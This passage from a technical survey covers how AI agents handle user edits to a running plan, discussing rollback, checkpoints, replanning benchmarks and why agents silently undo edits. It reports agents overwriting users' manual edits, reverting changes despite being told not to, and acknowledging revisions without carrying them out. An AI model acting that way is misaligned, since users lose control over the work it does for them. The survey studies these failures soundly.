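An action's class can also depend on the edit. Suppose the agent has already emailed the price report. If the user rewrites the summary, sending a corrected version is probably enough. If the user deletes the email step because the recipient should never have seen the prices, a second email won't undo the disclosure. Zhai and colleagues' definition allows for this because it requires compensation to be acceptable under the revised request. But in their experiments, each tool has a fixed class, and sending an email is always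 compensable.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Their method, the Revision Absorber, has three stages:

1. Go through the executed actions in order, skipping the idempotent and reversible ones. For each of the others, ask a language model whether it still fits the revised request, and stop at the first that doesn't.
2. From that action onwards, undo the reversible actions and compensate for the compensable ones. Use a fallback for any irreversible action.
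3. Cut the context back to just before the conflicting action and plan the rest from the current state of the world.

If no action conflicts, the agent keeps all its work and plans the remaining steps.

As published, the second stage runs from the earliest action to the latest. This can cause trouble when a later action builds on an earlier one. For example, if the agent created a folder and then a file inside it, it should delete the file first.

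Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point is optimal under certain assumptions. If k is the last action the agent keeps, the quantity to minimise is

cost(k) = C_comp(k) + C_waste(k),

where C_comp is the cost of compensation and C_waste is the cost of the work the agent throws away. If b is the earliest conflicting action, the best choice is k = b − 1. The proof assumes that:

- the actions the agent keeps fit the revised request exactly when every compensable or irreversible action among them does
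- going back further never makes compensation cheaper
- going back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

The agent therefore has to go back past b, and gains nothing by going further. But the theorem compares only single cut-off points, so it doesn't show that the agent should discard everything after b.

Suppose the price-report agent emailed its competitor list to Ana for checking, then fetched both years' prices and saved them in euros. The user then changes the recipient to Ben. The email to Ana is the earliest step that conflicts with the edit, so the agent would delete the euro file and remove both sets of prices from its context, even though none of that work depended on who received the list.

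*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows dependencies rather than treating every later step as suspect. It starts from a record in the agent's memory that someone has identified as faulty, traces everything that used the record, keeps any result with independent support, and reruns only what the final answer needs.

This method answered 85.3% of 150 test cases correctly, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. However, the failure recurred more often when the agent reused the repaired memory (26.6% against 12.1%). The method needs an agent that records which information each step used, and like the Revision Absorber, it can't undo an irreversible action.

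### The experiment with mid-run revisions

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. The main experiment used the language model DeepSeek-V3 and split 1,008 runs equally among seven methods.

The researchers sent the revision immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and wrote it to contradict that action. In the event task, for example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. A separate DeepSeek model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5, checking the agent's account against what its tools had done.

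| Method | Quality | Executed steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Add the revision and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

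The other two methods used regular checkpoints or always went back to the first compensable action, and scored 2.96 and 2.90.

Restarting discarded 14.6 times as many steps as rolling back to the earliest conflict, with no statistically significant difference in quality. Across a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the quality difference ranged from 0.27 points worse with rollback to 0.05 points better. But rolling back took only about 9% fewer steps in total than restarting, and it used about 17% more tokens.

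The ratio of 14.6 also depends on when the revisions arrived. Each revision contradicted the action the agent had just taken, so the method usually had only one step to discard. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in simulations that replaced the language model with a deterministic program. When the revision came right after the first compensable or irreversible action, rollback discarded 0.49 steps and a restart discarded 5.33. When it came after all such actions, rollback discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67, a ratio of less than four.

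The quality scores varied with the type of revision:

| Revision | Closest plan edit | Known from the start | Roll back | Restart | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a requirement | Add a step | 3.94 | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.63 |
| Narrow a requirement | Rewrite a step | 3.33 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 1.92 |
| Replace a requirement | Rewrite a step | 3.68 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| Cancel a requirement | Delete a step | 4.94 | 2.94 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
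| Change the order | Move a step | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 2.93 |

Rollback helped most, compared with carrying on, when the revision narrowed a requirement, such as by setting a budget limit the agent had already broken. It made almost no difference when the user added something. Zhai and colleagues call cancellation the easiest type for every method, but rollback scored higher on additions and changes of order than on cancellations. Cancellation also had the largest gap between rollback and an agent that knew the revision from the start, which suggests that deleting a step late in a run may be especially hard to handle well.

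Rollback didn't always improve the result. When the agent had only idempotent and reversible tools, rollback and carrying on both scored 3.70, although the paper's scores by tool set are inconsistent with its overall averages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the revision (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48. With GPT-4o-mini, rollback beat carrying on by only 0.03 points. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can replan coherently after compensation.

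### When the executed steps only read information

The Revision Absorber doesn't help with the earlier example in which the user rewrites s1 to "European competitors only" after s1 and s2 have run. Both steps only read information, so the method skips them, finds no conflict and leaves the non-European prices in the context.

The theorem's first assumption fails here because the executed steps don't fit the revised request, even though neither step changed the world. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the language model's compatibility check would cover earlier reads that matter, but their algorithm runs that check only on compensable and irreversible actions. The algorithm would also skip a spreadsheet of prices the agent had saved, since creating a file is reversible.

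The agent doesn't necessarily have to repeat the two steps. What it should do depends on how the user rewrote s1:

| New version of s1 | What the agent can keep | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| European competitors only | The prices of European companies | Filter the list and the prices |
| Include online resellers | Everything it has fetched | Find the resellers and fetch their prices |
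| Competitors for a different product | Possibly nothing | Run s1 and s2 again |

Telling the agent about the change may not be enough to make it filter the old data. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a web agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it corrected the form and had the site recalculate the route.

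Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value after a newer one has appeared in the context. When open-source models answered wrongly, the researchers could still recover the new value from the models' internal states, so the models had kept the update but failed to select it. Tests on two model families linked this failure to attention that favoured the old value.

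Long-term memory has a similar problem. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin asked a question that assumed they still lived in Seattle. The memory system ranked the old Seattle record first and the best Austin record tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. Both records were available, but the system had no reliable way to decide which one applied.

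Information can also go out of date without any edit to the plan. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent still said that an order of 60 didn't qualify. An agent that returns to an early step after a user edit should check whether the source has changed since the agent last read it.

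Hiding old results also carries a risk. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tests agents that replace older tool results with a short placeholder, and notes that an old result can become useful again if the plan changes. For example, if the user later restores the non-European competitors, the agent will need the prices it hid.

A better option is to keep the old information but mark it as no longer current. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) does this for research agents with a graph that links sources to the claims, plans and drafts based on them. When new evidence undermines a claim, the system marks whatever depended on it as stale or retracted and keeps findings that have other support. In the price report, the system could mark the non-European prices as out of scope and leave the rest available.

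On two research benchmarks, agents with DeepRewind found 3.6 percentage points more of the expected insights on average. The gain came from the whole system, which also stops agents from accepting some claims too early. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check the graph's predictions against correct answers.

### Leaving executed steps unchanged

In PLOVER, the system that Venkatesan and colleagues built, revisions can change only the pending steps. If Cₜ is the list of executed steps at time t, every revision must satisfy

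Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ.

This applies even to a full replan. A user of PLOVER therefore couldn't rewrite s1 after it had run, but could add a pending step such as "Remove companies outside Europe from the list and the prices". The plan would then show both the original search and the correction. If the agent had already sent an email, the plan would keep that step and add another to send a correction or an apology.

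Leaving completed steps unchanged keeps the plan a reliable record of what happened and preserves valid work that came after a mistake. But an unchanged step's result may no longer be right, so the agent has to trace where that result was used and add enough pending steps to correct it everywhere. Venkatesan and colleagues found that errors that had already spread through several dependent steps were the hardest to repair, and that some needed to be corrected earlier, during planning.

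### Checkpoints and rewind

Some agents let users return to a saved state. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, saves a checkpoint before every message from the user. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only one, what the agent knows may no longer match the files. For example, after the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist.

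According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind doesn't restore:

- files that the agent changed through shell commands
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task
- most changes that the user or another session made separately
- files that the project reaches through symbolic or hard links.

It also can't recall a message or cancel a booking, because it tracks only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. The checkpoints correspond to the user's messages, not the steps of a plan, so if the agent takes ten steps after one message, the user can't rewind to the end of step six. Anthropic's toolkit for developers lets a program store several restore points, but it doesn't track changes made through shell commands either.

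*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, so they stay consistent. It also carries information from the abandoned attempt into the new one. An agent that returned to the point before s2 could therefore keep a note of the prices it had already found.

Features for undoing an agent's work are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

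An agent can avoid some of these problems by delaying actions that it can't undo. *Cordon* (2026) lets agents roll back local changes, and lets a system hold messages and other outside effects until it has checked them. *Atomix* (2026) likewise holds irreversible actions until the system is ready to commit them, because a compensating action can't recall a message that has already gone out.

An agent preparing the price report could keep the email in an outbox for a few minutes in case the user makes a late edit. But an agent can't delay every action. If an agent booking a trip needs a hotel's confirmation number to apply for a visa, it has to book the room first.

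## How well do language models revise a plan from a user's instruction?

Once an agent has dealt with the executed steps, it still needs a plan for the pending ones. If the user typed the change as a message, a language model has to turn that message into a revised plan. The experiments below all used written instructions or feedback. In some, a model had to correct a faulty plan before a run, and in others, the task changed while an agent was working on it. None tested how a model responds when a user edits the plan directly during a run.

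### Three ways to revise with a model, and one without

Suppose the user of the price report wants the agent to check the prices for gaps before converting them to euros. A model can make this change in three ways.

It can rewrite the whole plan. The model reads the plan P and the instruction Δ, then writes out a complete new plan:

P′ = planner(P, Δ).

It can rewrite only a part, S, that the user has selected. A program then fits the replacement back into the rest of the plan, an operation written here as ⊕:

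P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P \ S).

Or it can write a list of edit operations for ordinary code to apply in order. For the gap check, the list would be:

1. Add the step "Check the prices for gaps".
2. Remove the links from s2 and s3 to s4.
3. Link s2 and s3 to the new step.
4. Link the new step to s4.

That is one new step and five changed links. A user who edits the plan directly makes the same six changes by hand. Code then applies the user's edits exactly, so any link the user forgets stays missing.

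| Method | What the model reads | What the model writes | What it can change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole plan | The plan and the instruction | A complete new plan | Any step |
| Rewrite a part | The selected steps, their inputs and outputs, and the instruction | A replacement for those steps | The selected steps |
| Edit list | The plan and the instruction | A list of operations | Any step the list mentions |
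| Direct edit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### The AMBIPOM benchmark

He and colleagues compared the three model-based methods using their AMBIPOM prototype. They damaged 200 correct plans to make 1,150 broken versions, each with an instruction for reversing the damage. To test adding a step, for example, they removed one and asked the model to put it back. They could then compare the model's revision with the original plan.

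The instructions covered seven operations: adding a step, rewording a step, assigning a step to a different agent, merging two sequential steps, merging two parallel steps, splitting a step into sequential steps, and splitting a step into parallel steps. GPT-4o revised the plans and GPT-4o-mini carried them out. OpenAI has since released successors to both models.

Whole-plan rewriting left between 97.3% and 100% of the untargeted steps unchanged, depending on the operation. At 97.3%, an agent revising a plan with five untargeted steps would make roughly one unrequested change in every seven revisions. Partial rewriting scored 100% only because the program copies everything outside the selection, and edit lists scored 100% because the program doesn't change steps the list doesn't mention.

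Preserving the other steps didn't make the revised plan work. He et al. ran the plans for a subset of 50 maths problems and checked the final answers. This subset had no splits, so it tested five operations.

| Instruction | Whole plan | Part only | Part, with the full plan in view | Edit list | Edit list, counting invalid lists as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 22% |
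| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 78% |
| Change the assigned agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% | 86% |
| Merge steps in sequence | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 20% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% | 12% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 43.6% |

The last column is a recalculation that counts a revision as a failure if the program couldn't apply it. The published accuracy figures leave these revisions out, which excludes 53 of the 250 edit lists but none of the whole-plan rewrites. Counting them removes the edit lists' apparent lead at rewording steps.

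Whole-plan rewriting may be even better at revising plans than its 84.0% score suggests. When the instruction was to change the assigned agent, the edit lists reproduced the correct plans, but 14% of the answers were still wrong, probably because GPT-4o-mini made errors while carrying out the plans. If so, no method could be expected to score above about 86%, and whole-plan rewriting fell short of that only when merging parallel steps.

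### Why the smaller revisions failed

Rewording a step takes one operation, while adding one also requires reconnecting the steps around it. Each operation in a list has to fit the plan left by the previous operations, so the model must keep track of a plan it never writes out. He et al. found that early mistakes carried through the rest of the list. The valid lists for adding a step produced plans that were, on average, one graph edit away from the correct plan, which was enough to make most of the answers wrong.

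An edit list lets a user inspect each operation. It may also suit plans whose items are less tightly connected. The iTIMO adapter that Yuan and colleagues tested on disrupted trips makes such edits and leaves the rest of the itinerary unchanged.

Partial rewriting had a different weakness in that the model wasn't shown how the rest of the plan used the selected steps. Showing it the full plan roughly tripled its accuracy at adding a step, but this was still less than half the accuracy of whole-plan rewriting. The wording of the instructions may account for some of the gap. Instructions for the whole plan referred to steps by number, while those for a selected part used phrases that only made sense alongside the selection.

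He and colleagues also let the model change the selected part's inputs and outputs. The program then rejected fewer replacements, but average accuracy on the maths problems fell from 54.5% to 18.7%, or from 65.7% to 50.6% when the model could see the full plan. The damage was greatest when the model split a step into parallel ones. The revised plans were about 17 graph edits away from the correct version, compared with 0.2 when the inputs and outputs were fixed. Keeping them fixed can sometimes rule out the right repair, but letting GPT-4o change them gave it more ways to break the plan.

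The benchmark included no instructions to delete or reorder steps. Every instruction also described the complete change, so the model never had to work out a repair by itself. A user who types "remove the currency conversion" doesn't mention that s5 needs rewriting too. The 84.0% is therefore probably too high for deletions like this one.

*iTIMO* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the dataset behind the adapter, does include deletion. Its itineraries need correction because language models altered real ones by replacing, adding or deleting a place. But few steps in a day of sightseeing depend on another step's result, so removing a museum is a much easier problem than removing s4.

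### Plans with natural faults

Faults that researchers design are neater than the mistakes models make, so He and colleagues asked three models to plan for the same 200 questions and looked for faulty plans. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, along with 16 that the program couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini produced 5. Most faults were wrong links or mismatched inputs and outputs, and many plans had several faults that affected one another.

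GPT-5.4 then tried to repair the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also played the user who writes the feedback. Revising the whole plan led to correct answers in about 20 cases, 16 of them maths problems, while revising a selected part led to a correct answer in one case.

This comparison put partial rewriting at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.4 had to find the faulty part before it could fix it. An agent responding to a user edit knows which step changed. But the edit can break a different step, as when deleting s4 breaks s5, so an agent that revises only the edited step can miss the fault. Even whole-plan revision left 31 of the 51 unrepaired, a far worse result than on the designed faults.

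In He and colleagues' user study, participants combined the methods, often requesting broad changes in words and then correcting details by hand.

### Interrupting web agents

The AMBIPOM benchmark changes a plan before anyone runs it, while *When Users Change Their Mind* introduces InterruptBench, which changes the request while an agent is working on a website. InterruptBench uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of site, including an online shop, a forum and a map service. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that restored the original meaning. The message could add a missing detail, correct a wrong one or withdraw an unnecessary one.

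The researchers first ran the initial request on its own, then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. The table below gives the percentage of tasks that met the final request, first without the message and then with it. The figures come from the paper's counts of paired outcomes and follow the definitions in its main text, because captions in the appendix swap two of the outcome labels.

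| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

The best model therefore failed on almost half the tasks. The revision tasks give the clearest evidence that agents used the new message, because agents almost never completed them without it. Retraction is the closest to deleting a step, but its results are harder to interpret. Every message was meant to be essential, yet Opus met the final request in 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the message. Each model also failed between 5 and 10 retraction tasks when it received the message, despite completing the same tasks without it. Some of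 these failures could be chance differences between runs.

Agents that adapted usually did so quickly, with success rates rising for about ten actions after the message and then levelling off. In the addition tasks, the message changed the average number of actions by less than one, but the models generated more text, from 38 extra tokens for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. The increase was often largest in failed runs. When Haiku failed both with and without the added detail, the interrupted run used about 2,600 more tokens than the uninterrupted one.

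When the user's message retracted a condition, all six models took fewer actions than they did without the message, and Opus took 8 fewer on average. This doesn't mean that interrupting an agent saves work, because the uninterrupted agents were pursuing a request with an unnecessary condition, which some of them may never have been able to satisfy.

Another test split the missing information across up to three messages of mixed types. Opus met the final request in 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly, from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, even though the third message supplied information the task required.

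The paper also claims that weaker models do worse when the message comes late in the run. That claim needs checking, because the paper's table has several identical rows for different models.

The common failures were continuing with an outdated assumption, leaving the website in a state that no longer matched the request, and giving an answer that didn't fit the new goal. One example is the agent described earlier that left the old starting point in a route form. But InterruptBench has no run in which the agent gets the full request at the start, so it can't show how many failures the interruption caused. Some of the tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption.

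### The same test with newer models

In *DynaRev* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested more recent models on 181 web tasks. They interrupted each agent with the instruction when it reached a particular stage, such as seeing the first list of flights, rather than at a fixed percentage of the run. This matters because agents reached the same stage at different points in their runs. In nearly half the tasks they examined, the earliest and latest agents were more than 40 percentage points apart.

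Some instructions added a requirement, and some replaced one. Others replaced a requirement only under a condition the agent had to check, as in "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable". The tasks averaged about seven requirements, and a task counted as a success only if the agent met all of them.

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks completed | Suitable immediate response | Average actions |
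|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% | 43.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% | 24.9 |

These scores show that mid-task changes remain difficult for current models, but they don't measure only how well models handle those changes. An agent that never got far enough to receive the next instruction still failed that instruction's requirements. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash helped build the tasks and judged the results, so its first place deserves some caution.

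An agent's first response to a new instruction wasn't a reliable sign of how well it would meet the changed requirements. The judge checked whether the agent's next actions suited the new instruction. All five agents passed this check about two-thirds of the time, but their completion rates ranged from 28% to 43%. Gemini met 72.0% of the changed requirements when it responded suitably and 69.6% when it didn't.

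Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison that InterruptBench lacks, giving each model the full request at the start in one run and in stages in another. They did this for only 30 tasks, and every instruction in those tasks added something to the request. Across the five models, staging improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left 40% unchanged. Qwen and GPT-6.1 Sol did better with staged requests on both sets of tasks, while Claude did worse on both. Models usually took more actions when they received the request in stages.

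Unlike those mixed results, *SteerSearch* (2026) found a clearer decline when it tested models that search for information while answering a question. Models trained only on single questions did worse when the same question arrived as a series of interruptions, so training may explain part of the difference between models. Neither comparison covers withdrawn requirements, which would be closer to deleting a step from a plan.

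### Continue, clear the history or start again

When a new instruction arrives, an agent can keep working, clear its conversation history or restart the task. Zhang and colleagues tested these options with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also tested rewriting the original request and all later changes as one up-to-date instruction.

| What happens when the instruction arrives | Requirements met | Actions | Tokens |
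|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 64.7% | 50.3 | 807,000 |
| Continue with one rewritten instruction | 71.8% | 44.9 | 659,000 |
| Clear the history, keep the browser as it is | 64.8% | 53.6 | 667,000 |
| Clear the history and rewrite the instruction | 66.3% | 52.8 | 673,000 |
| Reset the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 | 692,000 |
| Reset the browser and rewrite the instruction | 52.5% | 61.5 | 844,000 |

Continuing with a rewritten instruction gave the best result and used the fewest actions and tokens. Resetting the browser lost useful progress, and some agents used up their 100 actions repeating earlier work. Clearing the history and rewriting the instruction is the closest of these options to replanning from the current state, since the agent keeps the results of its earlier actions but not its earlier reasoning. This scored 5.5 points lower than rewriting the instruction without clearing the history.

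An agent could handle a plan edit the same way, by giving the model only the edited plan instead of the original plan and a series of corrections. That might also help the models described earlier that answered from an outdated value in their context. But the evidence comes from one model on a subset of the tasks, and the instructions changed the goal rather than a plan.

### When a new request displaces an old one

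A model can follow the latest instruction but break an earlier one. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) added requirements to 120 travel-planning requests over two or three turns. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both since superseded. Some requirements, such as the type of hotel room, affected one kind of booking, while the budget affected the whole trip.

*HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, points out that a change to the budget can force coordinated changes across several days. Even so, Oh and colleagues found that a late budget was easier for models to handle than a late requirement about a single kind of booking. When the budget came last, GPT-4o's plans met it 63% of the time, compared with 47% when the booking requirement came last. For Llama, the figures were 67% and 45%. Plans that had been within budget often exceeded it after the model accommodated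 a later request.

In a separate test, Oh and colleagues added a preference that the budget couldn't cover, such as eating at highly rated restaurants "if possible". The correct response was to stay within the budget, but GPT-4o exceeded it in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. In the price report, a model could similarly follow an instruction to add more competitors but drop the user's earlier request to use local currencies. The study tested only added requirements, so its results don't show what happens when a user changes or withdraws one.

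Models can also break a rule they have just learned. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on planning 307 household tasks under hidden constraints, such as the house having no iron or the user disliking tools that produce a lot of heat. Whenever a plan broke a constraint, a simulated user revealed that constraint and the model tried again. GPT-5 performed best, with 67.75% of its final plans acceptable, compared with 34.53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

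On average, models broke known user constraints 0.50 times per task and known constraints on the available tools 0.30 times. They also encountered nearly three times as many user constraints as tool constraints, so they may have been no more likely to break any particular user constraint. About 18% of tasks ended early because the model repeated violations without discovering anything new.

An agent can acknowledge a change without carrying it out. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents whose users switched goals during a conversation, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. In the new airline tasks, GPT-4o "recovered" from 92.2% of the switches and Gemini from 48.6%. Gemini often failed because it continued with the earlier goal for several turns.

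Rana and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered from a goal switch if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the user over to a person, even if it didn't achieve the goal. Claude recovered from 79.2% of switches, fewer than GPT-4o, but its overall task score was higher (69.9% against 59.5%). In the new retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant, mostly because it repeated the same lookups.

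## Why do agents silently undo user edits?

An agent can silently undo a user's edit in the written plan or in its own behaviour. In the first case, the user deletes s4, the currency conversion, and later finds it back in the plan. In the second, the plan still shows s4 as deleted, but the report arrives in euros anyway. A program can find a lost edit by comparing two versions of the plan, but to find an edit that the agent didn't follow, it has to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

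Agents undo some edits while revising the plan. Repair that minimises plan distance can favour restoring a deleted step, and a model that rewrites the whole plan may change steps nobody mentioned. The four causes below can undo an edit even when the agent isn't revising the plan.

None of the experiments in this section had a user edit a running plan. Researchers either changed written requirements during a conversation or altered a plan before the run. The documented cases come from the user forum of the programming tool Cursor. They show that agents do overwrite or ignore users' changes, but not how often.

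### Writing from an old copy

Database designers have a name for the simplest cause, the "lost update" problem. Two programs read the same record, each changes its own copy, and whichever saves last erases the other's change. An agent and a user who share a plan can do the same:

| Order | What happens | Stored plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the whole plan and starts s3 | s3 pending, s4 pending |
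| 2 | The user deletes s4 and saves | s3 pending, no s4 |
| 3 | The agent finishes s3 and marks it as done in its own copy | s3 pending, no s4 |
| 4 | The agent saves its whole copy | s3 done, s4 pending |

The agent was only recording that s3 was done, and it restored s4 unintentionally. It can't tell the user about the reversal because it never read the edit. Longer steps leave more time for this to happen. Similarly, if the user's editor holds the older copy, saving it erases the agent's progress, and the agent may run s3 again.

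A reply in the Cursor forum thread *2.0 - Plan mode not update plan.md* says that in Plan mode, plans could be overwritten and the original version lost, and that later requests didn't update the plan file. Users also report losing code. In *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits*, about a version built in April 2026, a reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that the agent could overwrite manual edits in later turns, even when the new request was unrelated to that code. The reply suggested saving manual edits in Git before the next request. Both reports fit the lost-update pattern, but they don't include the sequence of reads and writes, so something else may have caused the losses.

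An agent can undo a user's edits to the plan even when it isn't allowed to change anything else. Ronacher (2025) quotes the instructions for a coding agent's plan mode, which forbid it to edit any file except the plan. The Excel agent that Kumar and colleagues built avoids much of this risk because the part that carries out the plan can't rewrite the steps.

### The old plan stays in the context

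Even if the stored plan is correct, the model may still have the original plan in its context, along with its own earlier reasoning about how to carry it out. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how much influence such outdated text keeps by hiding a piece of information from a model and recording how far the model's output scores moved. The average effect was 14.7 while the information was current and 6.3 after something newer had replaced it, so replaced information kept a little under half its influence. It kept some influence in all eight model versions tested.

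*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this leads to wrong answers. It reveals each of 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and tool use to a model over several messages. In one task, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either confirms the change or drops it. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

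| What happens partway through | Closest plan edit | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No edit | 55.4% |
| The user clarifies a requirement | No edit | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and confirms it | Rewrite a step | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and drops it | Make an edit, then undo it | 47.4% |

A confirmed change lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, but clarifying a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy by 4.4, so most of the loss came from the longer conversation. A dropped change lowered accuracy by 3.6 points more than clarification did.

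Chen and colleagues also examined answers that went wrong only after a proposed change. When the user had confirmed the change, 31% of these errors contained the outdated requirement, and when the user had dropped it, 60% contained the rejected proposal. In another test of four models, proposing and dropping four changes in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four clarifications. A user who tries several versions of a step before returning to the original may therefore cause more errors than one who makes a single correction.

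Other experiments also suggest that a single correction does little harm. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that revising two details lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems from 99% to 97%. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the user switched twice to a different but related task. *From Tools to Teammates* (2025) reports that models followed an instruction less well the more often the user had updated it.

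*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studies requirements that a user adds and then withdraws, the closest match to deleting a step. In Zhu's example, a user asks a coding assistant to include an `audit_log` function in every program and later cancels the request. The assistant keeps adding the function, sometimes next to a comment that the function has been removed.

Zhu asked models to write short programs containing several empty helper functions, then withdrew the request for one of them. An 8-billion-parameter model included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there were two such requests and in 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models almost never included it. But the models wrote only one program each time, after the withdrawal, so they had no earlier work of their own to copy. An agent that has already converted one set of prices may be more likely to convert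 the next.

Some failures after a revision have causes other than outdated text. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements in different versions. One version stated the requirements directly, while others gave an old rule and then its replacement, or a temporary rule and then its cancellation. Of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, there were 35 where it failed with at least one of four other versions.

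This is weaker evidence against the old text than it looks, because simply repeating the requirements caused 19 failures, more than replacing a rule (8) or cancelling one (13). Agents also give different results from one run to the next, and each case gave them four more chances to fail. Average success was nearly the same, at 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the others.

These studies suggest that a capable model will usually follow one clear edit even with the old plan in its context. Failures are more likely with smaller models, with many edits, and when the user has made a change and then withdrawn it.

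### The plan on screen isn't the plan in use

An agent can also keep more than one copy of its plan and may follow a copy the user didn't edit. In the Cursor thread *Isn't manually editing an agent plan supported?*, a user describes changing a dialog box's title in the plan file from "Test 123" to "New title". The agent still built the dialog with the old title. When the user asked for the same change in the chat, the agent updated the file and used the new title.

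This suggests the agent was working from the conversation and the file was only a copy. A reply in the thread called it a known issue and explained that manual edits to the file didn't always sync while the agent was running or updating the plan.

In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a user of a late-2025 version corrected wrong file paths in a plan. The user then started a separate agent, gave it the full plan and asked it to do one step, but the agent saved the files to the old paths. A new agent shouldn't have had access to an earlier conversation, so it may have received an outdated copy of the plan. The report doesn't show the text it was given.

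Agents can miss edits to files for a similar reason. Direct changes aren't part of the chat, so the agent usually doesn't know about them, according to a reply in *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but the agent may still undo it. According to a reply in *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, Cursor gives the agent a list of the user's manual edits between turns and tells it to leave reverted changes alone, but the model treats this as "a guideline, not a hard rule" and still sometimes undoes an edit. The agent in this case has the information it needs, so the failure has to come from how the model uses it.

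Agents that divide work among sub-agents can have the same problem. Suppose the price-report agent sends s4 to a sub-agent just before the user deletes that step. The main plan will update at once, but the sub-agent will still convert the prices unless it receives an instruction to stop.

### Trained habits override the plan

A model may also have learned a way of working that is stronger than the plan it receives. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard plan has four phases:

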